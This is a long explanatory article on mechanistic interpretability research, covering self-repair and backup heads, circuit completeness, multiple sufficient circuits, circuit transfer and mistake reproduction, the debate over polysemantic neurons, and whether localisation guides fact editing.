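Language models also contain spare components, some of which take over only after researchers ablate another component. In the circuit for choosing the right name, three heads copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name. They called the eight with the most direct influence backup heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like the original three, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the wrong name.

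McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers and named it after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance:

- the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer;
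- the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

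Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident, and so favours networks that keep working when that happens.

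### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. A positive value doesn't mean that another component has taken over the head's function.

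Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so everything left in it counts for more. If S′ is the scale after ablation, and no later component responds,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the direct effect

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. A logit difference should be less affected, because a difference of 3.5 grows by only 0.07 at the same ratio.

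The replacement value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91 per cent of those tokens when they used replacement values from other prompts, and on all of them when they used zeros.

A network also appears to repair an ablation when later neurons had been erasing part of the ablated component's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes the subtraction as well, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues observed this erasure in late MLP blocks. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons per prompt, although many other neurons also changed slightly. For one head in Llama 7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last block offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent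 of cases. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

A backup head gives the network another route to the answer when a head is ablated. Normalisation and erasure also make the ablated head look less important than it was, but they add nothing that could replace it.

### How complete is the repair?

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in three Pythia models, three GPT-2 models and the much larger Llama 7B. They used ordinary text rather than one narrow task, and studied each head on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, while ablating heads in the early layers tended to do extra damage.

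The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head still lowered the logit somewhat. For the same head, the repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. For a few heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablation.

Some of this self-repair may be a side effect of how models normally run. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added, even without ablation. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer push in the missing direction, particularly early in the model, though they caution that this effect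 could have a separate cause. GPT-2 shows self-repair without the normal cancellation, so cancellation can't be the full explanation.

Self-repair affects removal curves more than keep-only curves. A keep-only test ablates the backup heads too, unless they are in the chosen set. A removal test leaves them active, so they can compensate for the ablated heads. The curve then falls more slowly, and the ranking may place important heads too low. Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches still mostly work, because heads differ so much in importance that underestimating one by a fraction rarely makes it look unimportant. They accept that borderline heads may be misclassified and that self-repair can be complete on narrow tasks. It is nearly complete on the name task, where ablating the three main copying heads reduces performance by only 5 per cent.

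### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues designed a completeness test to find out whether a circuit leaves such alternatives out. Let C be the circuit, M the full model, K any set of components from the circuit, and F the average logit difference. Then

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

A complete circuit should respond to every removal as the full model does. In the toy model where any one of A, B and C is enough, a circuit containing only A has perfect faithfulness. But if A is removed (K = {A}), the empty circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 100 per cent using B and C, so the circuit's incompleteness equals the full size of the behaviour. A circuit containing all three components is complete because it scores the same as the model whichever of them are removed.

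A simpler test is the special case in which K is the whole circuit, so the model runs without any of it. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses this test to check whether the circuit is necessary. If the circuit holds the information the model needs, the rest of the network should perform badly on its own.

The 26-head name circuit has 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads with the same role gave small gaps. When the researchers chose heads greedily to maximise the gap, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's full logit difference. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common. Some removals therefore affect even this carefully built circuit differently from the full model.

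The completeness requirement also explains much of the circuit's size. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit was therefore better on sufficiency alone, but it failed the easier completeness tests because the model did much better than the circuit when both lost the same group of heads.

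The full model is always complete, so completeness alone would favour including everything. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked that each head in the circuit matters once some other set of heads has been removed. Backup heads have to be tested this way because removing them has little effect while the main copying heads still work. Every head passed, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

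### Gates that settle differently in each run

Different searches can also find different sufficient sets for the same task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted all the gates together by gradient descent to make the right answers more likely.

The position of a single gate is hard to interpret. It may be near 1 because the head helps, or because closing it would make no difference. So Nam and colleagues first fitted the gates without any extra pressure, then continued twice from that point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If G⁺ and G⁻ are the resulting values,

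- facilitation = G⁻, which is high if the gate stays open despite the push to close it;
- interference = 1 − G⁺, which is high if the gate stays closed despite the push to open it;
- irrelevance = G⁺ · (1 − G⁻), which is high if the gate simply follows the push.

A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 each for facilitation and interference. Nam and colleagues ablated heads in order of these scores. Ablating facilitating heads lowered performance, ablating interfering heads raised it, and ablating irrelevant heads hardly changed it.

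They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, a head counts as facilitating if its score is at least 0.5. The second column averages over the models and runs, and the next two are for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the share of heads that would be facilitating at least once if each run chose heads at random at the average rate.

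| Task | Facilitating in a typical run | In all ten runs | In at least one run | In at least one run, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 26% | 1.4% | 69% | 95% |
| Common sense | 27% | 19% | 60% | 96% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 25% | 75% | Over 99% |

The sets of heads found in the ten runs overlapped only partly. For syntax, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads helped in every run, whereas for mathematics about 260 did. The typical, all-run and at-least-one figures would be equal if every run had found the same set, and practically no head would appear in all ten if the runs had chosen at random. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap. Some of the variation could still come from the fitting, since a head with a very small effect may end up on either side of 0.5.

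The same head can also help in one run and interfere in another, depending on which other heads are active. For syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5 per cent of heads were facilitating at least once and 59.2 per cent were interfering at least once. The shares add up to 127.7 per cent, so at least 27.7 per cent of heads were both.

The mathematics result also shows why a removal count should be reported with the number of components needed to support the behaviour. In the same model, Bair and colleagues more than halved accuracy on school word problems by removing five heads. The problem sets differ, but since the core supporting the behaviour numbers in the hundreds, the model looks much more like the toy model that requires every component than the one with spare copies.

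### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) optimised switches on the edges of GPT-2 to find one circuit for the name task, then searched for a different one by penalising reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, yet each picks the right name on every test prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but even with the penalty it is about twice the overlap expected between random sets of these sizes, which is about 46 edges.

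Both circuits also pass the necessity test. With either removed, the model chooses the right name about 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But removing the first circuit leaves 93 per cent of the second in place, and the second, when intact, can do the task alone. The model may fail because removing one circuit also removes the 96 edges it shares with the other, or because the remaining edges interfere. Either way, the simple necessity test can miss an alternative that shares a few essential parts with the circuit. A completeness test that removed only the unshared edges might detect it.

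Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because both circuits exist in normal operation, without any component having to fail first. Their test can't quite establish this, because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero. It shows that each circuit can do the task, but not that the intact model uses both. They also scored the circuits by accuracy, a lenient measure. They report one circuit of only three edges, and they found other good circuits after excluding any one of the three. If three edges are enough to pass a task on this score, passing it may be weak evidence of how the model usually arrives at its answer.

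There is some evidence that intact models use parallel routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 analysis of Llama 2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

No search can list all the sufficient sets in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed them all for very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork alone, and 85 gave the right output every time. On average, each of the 85 had 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

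The figure of 85 probably overstates the number of distinct mechanisms. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and an exhaustive count includes both. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. In the toy model where any one component is enough, the three smallest circuits are the same size.

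*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning several pathways are each enough to cause the same result. It recommends more targeted interventions, which can separate the pathways, rather than simply preferring smaller explanations.

It is unclear how closely the small networks resemble language models. Part of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits, so the problem persisted on a somewhat harder task. But networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, so they might also have fewer valid explanations.

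### Does it matter which set a search finds?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If a circuit lets researchers predict or control what a model does, they may not mind that another circuit would work equally well. A more modest version requires only that repeated searches find most of the same important components. The mathematics heads roughly meet that standard. The copying circuits for common and rare words also roughly meet it, but in a different way, since their edges are largely interchangeable.

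The syntax heads don't meet this standard, and the name circuits fall further short of it as researchers find more of them. As Chen, Jin and colleagues collected 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. However, their search penalised overlap, so the result shows how different two circuits can be, not how much circuits from ordinary searches differ.

One sufficient set is enough to build a smaller network for a single task. Disabling a capability is harder, because it means breaking every route to it, including any through backup heads that respond to the damage. The size of one sufficient set doesn't measure how much must be removed, so researchers need a removal curve.

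None of these purposes requires the much stronger claim that the remaining components are unused, which would have to hold for other tasks as well. In the four Llama models, Nam and colleagues classed 63 per cent of heads as irrelevant to syntax but only 39 per cent as irrelevant to mathematics. At least 24 per cent of the heads were therefore irrelevant to syntax but not to mathematics.

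## What does a small set tell us about how the model works?

Researchers who find a small sufficient set may have found only one of several. They need evidence beyond a keep-only curve to conclude that the set produces the behaviour on all prompts of that kind, that it reaches its answers the way the full model does, that a list of its members explains the behaviour, or that it is the best place to intervene.

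### The same task in different words

Researchers usually test a circuit on fresh prompts, so a circuit that passes can't depend on particular names or objects. But these prompts tend to come from the same few sentence templates. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on more varied prompts. They wrote variants of four tasks that keep the rule for the right answer but change the complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, one variant of the name task has three people instead of two.

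They ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each variant and kept the top 5 per cent. They then tested each circuit on 200 fresh prompts from its own variant and on prompts from the others. For a circuit from variant A tested on variant B,

shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. The table covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and leaves out tasks that a model couldn't do reliably.

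| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On the name task, 20 of the 42 transfers succeeded, counting each direction separately. In GPT-2 small, the model researchers have used most to study this task, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways.

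One of the large failures was in the box task, where the prompt lists objects and their boxes, then asks what one box contains. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

One-way transfer can occur without two separate mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may include everything the easier one needs, plus some extra parts. Rai and colleagues therefore regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Even in those pairs, the median overlap implies that the circuits share about 62 per cent of their edges, compared with 70 per cent for pairs that transfer both ways.

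The search could also cause some failures, because a second search on the same variant might select different edges. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not this variation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but those edges were largely interchangeable. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is harder to explain this way.

Researchers could instead put all the variants into one dataset and find a single circuit that works on all of them. This would give a more general circuit, but not necessarily a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition prompts and box prompts in equal numbers. The faithfulness scores for Llama, with 5 per cent of its edges kept, were:

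| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. So it is mostly a combination of the two circuits. Researchers couldn't tell this from its high scores, and if they hadn't known that there were two tasks, they might have described it as one mechanism.

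Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts with similar edge scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, and test these hypotheses by scoring each circuit on the other clusters.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit could get the right answers without working as the model does. One way to check is to run the circuit on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the circuit contains the computation that determines the model's answers, it should give the same wrong answers.

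Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured this separately for right and wrong answers. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a mistake means the model ranks the name of the person giving the drink above the correct name. The table shows how often each circuit's answer matched the model's when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its mean.

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
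|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Found by ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Found by Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's mistakes. All four circuits reproduce fewer, because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one.

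An average over all prompts hides this because GPT-2 small is rarely wrong on this task. In one test set, it was wrong on only 225 of 26,000 prompts. At the rates in the table, the hand-built circuit would agree with the model on about 98.8 per cent of such prompts. A rule that always picked the right name would agree on 99.1 per cent, even though it contains no information about the model.

Larger circuits don't necessarily fix the problem. The EAP-IG circuit has a fifth of GPT-2 small's edges and still misses more than half of the model's mistakes. It does better than the smaller circuits, but size may not be the only reason, because it comes from a different search. On docstring completion in a small four-layer model, ACDC found circuits of 52 and 129 edges. The larger one matched more of the model's mistakes (53.3 per cent against 37.2) but fewer of its right answers (67.7 against 74.8).

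The gap also appears in larger models. On hard multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's edges matched 80.3 per cent of the full model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. A gap remained for most of the circuit sizes tested. Both figures must reach 100 per cent when the circuit includes every edge, so the question is how many edges a circuit needs to reproduce the model's mistakes as well.

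Part of the gap exists because the model's mistakes are often close calls, and a small error in the circuit can reverse a lead of 0.1 logits much more easily than a lead of 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers that had equally small leads. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hard science questions, with 2 per cent of the edges kept, this lowered agreement on right answers from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent, which is below the 54.9 per cent agreement on mistakes. Close calls can explain the whole gap in this case. On the name task, a gap remained for every circuit in the table, so close calls can't explain all of it.

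Another possible cause is that the search examples include few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC search on the name task, giving mistakes half of the total weight. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. In the Gemma experiment, 38 per cent of the search examples were already mistakes, so rarity can't be the main reason there.

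They also searched for parts missing from the hand-built name circuit. They selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one kind of position in the sentence. On the 26,000 prompts, these additions raised agreement on the model's mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on its right answers by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit therefore reproduces about 137 more mistakes and about 106 fewer right answers. Overall agreement rises by only about 0.1 points, so the usual average would barely distinguish the two circuits.

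Some of the recovered mistakes pass through heads that were already in the original circuit. In one prompt, restoring the missing heads changes what the name-copying heads attend to, and the answer changes from "Sara" to "Courtney", the full model's incorrect answer. The original circuit got this prompt right because averages had replaced the signals that cause this change in attention.

The original circuit may still be a reasonable account of how GPT-2 chooses the right name, if the model's mistakes come from influences outside the circuit. It is less helpful for explaining why the model failed on a particular input, because a circuit that gives the right answer there has left out the cause of the failure. Reproducing mistakes doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. Zhang and colleagues found that simply shifting the scores towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many mistakes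 as some of their more elaborate repairs.

### Knowing where without knowing what

Even if a small set passes these tests, a list of its members gives only their locations. The list of 26 heads became an explanation when Wang and colleagues worked out what groups of heads do, such as detecting a repeated name or copying the remaining one. A list of 200 neurons with no description of what each computes is much less useful, even if the neurons reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

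Even a small set of components is hard to describe if each one has several functions. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for instance, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Studying such a neuron's role in one behaviour may teach us little about its role in another.

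The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features. The first feature raises the activation of both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the model has as many neurons as features.

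On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, contrary to the usual view, most neurons in large language models have one main job, and that researchers misread the evidence against this. Cammarata had helped to establish that evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-authored influential work on neurons in image models in 2020 and started a project at OpenAI to interpret language model neurons automatically.

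Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter because it is easy to invent a common theme for two pictures after seeing them, and a good description should also fit pictures that weren't used to come up with it.

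Cammarata proposes that a neuron in a language model starts with one pattern and then grows related "offshoots". In an example quoted in the newsletter thezvi, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" and to what looked like random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they were words containing "pr".

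He also gives estimates for two models:

| Model | What Cammarata assessed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3 32B | Neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. thezvi notes that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The models, the tools and the standard for success all differ. GPT-2 XL's neurons are the same as they were in 2023, so the rise to 70 per cent within that model doesn't measure a change in them. Sampling error from drawing 500 neurons would move the 70 per cent by only about 4 points either way. How strictly one judges a "main meaning" could move it much more, and HeadTopics'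 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the Qwen percentages depend on the thresholds used.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. How many jobs the "diy" neuron has depends on the definition. One can count a single job with an offshoot, because the neuron's history connects the parts, or two jobs, because a spelling pattern and a phrase about home repairs have different uses in a sentence.

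Nanda also doubts that good descriptions of single neurons would add up to a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article, he gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone could describe both neurons accurately and still know nothing about what they do in combination.

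Other researchers were more critical, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper, which other researchers will need before they can check the estimates.

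If he is right, small sets of neurons will be easier to interpret. A set of 200 neurons has 400 poles, and at the rates for Qwen3 32B only 8 to 16 of them would be a mystery. Researchers would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another, which Cammarata's own account also seems to require. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes neurons as "control flow", meaning that they often let signals through one region of the network or hold them back. If so, knowing what activates a neuron is at most half of an explanation, because its function depends on what it does to later components.

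A good explanation also lets us make predictions that a list of components doesn't. Because Gao and colleagues knew that their sparse model's bracket circuit takes an average, they could predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists. They could not have predicted this from the number of nodes or edges in the circuit.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on factual knowledge gave an early reason to doubt that a small set is a good guide to editing. The case for using one is that if a few components produce a behaviour, changing them should alter it with little damage elsewhere.

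In 2022, Meng and colleagues hid the subject of a factual prompt with noise, then restored activations one place at a time. In the GPT models they studied, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. They therefore built ROME, an editing method that rewrites weights in one such MLP block and can, for example, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

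Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is easiest to overwrite at the layers where restoration recovers it best. They found that the restoration results gave no useful guidance on which MLP layer to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where the fact didn't appear to be stored. Which layer was edited predicted success far better than the restoration effect did.

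Components add to a running sum, so the one that contributes most to an answer isn't necessarily the only place, or the best place, to change it. Suppose one block contributes 3 to the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" and a later block contributes 1, for a total of 4. An edit that makes either block contribute 5 less brings the total to −1, which reverses the preference. Restoring a component's activation also restores what earlier components contributed to it, so a large effect needn't mean that the component's own weights store the fact.

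Hase and colleagues did find a relation between localisation and editing success in one of their problems, where the edit had to make the model give the original answer even when noise hid the subject. The restoration test does something close to this, so localisation may be a better guide when the planned change resembles the intervention that found the components.

Later work on localisation found a case where knowing what components do was more useful than ranking them by their effect on the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared components chosen for that effect with components linked to a particular step, looking up facts about the subject. Training only the second group produced edits that held up better when the question was asked in another form, and it made the removed facts harder to relearn.

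Successful editing at a location is also poor evidence that the behaviour is localised there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at each location they tested and found a case in which edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. An edit at a favoured set of heads therefore needs to be compared with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere, much as a cumulative curve needs to be compared with curves for random sets of the same size.

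Bair and colleagues' removal tests support using the five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B to switch off the model's mathematical ability, but a removal curve can't show whether training those heads is a good way to improve its arithmetic.

### What researchers can use a small set for

A small set of components is practical to study. The extension to the name circuit, for example, reduced 3,574 candidates to 63, and Zhang and colleagues could then trace how some of the 63 produced particular mistakes. The set does not have to be unique for this, as long as it is small enough to examine and sufficient under a test that suits the question.

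A small set also supports a causal prediction about the tested kind of prompt. If researchers keep these components, give all the others the stated replacement values, and draw new prompts from the same source, the average score should be close to the reported one. This is more than a correlation because it predicts the result of an intervention. The circuit for the first object in the box task meets this standard with a score of 0.93. That result still holds even though the circuit fails on the eighth object. The failure shows a limit of the prediction, and researchers can find such limits only by testing other variants.

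Finally, researchers can use counts to compare models if they keep the unit, prompts, search, replacement values and score the same. Elimadi's two copies of GPT-2 met these conditions, so the difference between their counts at high faithfulness is informative even if neither count is the smallest possible. Comparisons are less reliable when the search works better on one model than on the other. EAP-IG, for example, appeared to work better on the smallest Pythia model than on a larger one.
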